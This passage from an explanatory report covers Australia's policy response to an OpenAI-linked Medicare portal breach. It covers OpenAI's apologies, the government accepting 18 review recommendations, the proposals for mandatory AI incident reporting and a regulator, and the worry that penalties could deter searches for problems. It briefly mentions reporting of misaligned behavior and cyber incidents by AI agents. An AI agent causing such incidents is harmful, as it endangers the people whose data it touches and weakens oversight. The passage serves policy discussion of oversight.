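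The two sides kept cooperating after the breach. OpenAI apologized on September 29 for both the incident and its response, and Albanese told reporters that the company had been constructive and open since the disclosure. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologized to members of parliament and described new internal measures. OpenAI had good reason to be helpful, because the government was already reviewing its rules.

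On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of that review, but it did not publish the findings behind them. The recommendation on reporting was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), although the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story, presents mandatory reporting as settled. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation created no duty and set no start date. The reporting would cover misaligned behavior as well as cyber incidents by AI agents, which is considerably broader than California's law. Britain has no such duty either, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade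 Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this among the gaps in the country's AI rules.

The Australian government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Large penalties for late reporting could discourage searches like the one that found this breach, much as lawyers reportedly told two phone companies not to look for Salt Typhoon. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring developers to record what their agents do and check those records regularly, and by counting the reporting deadline from when a proper check would have revealed the problem.
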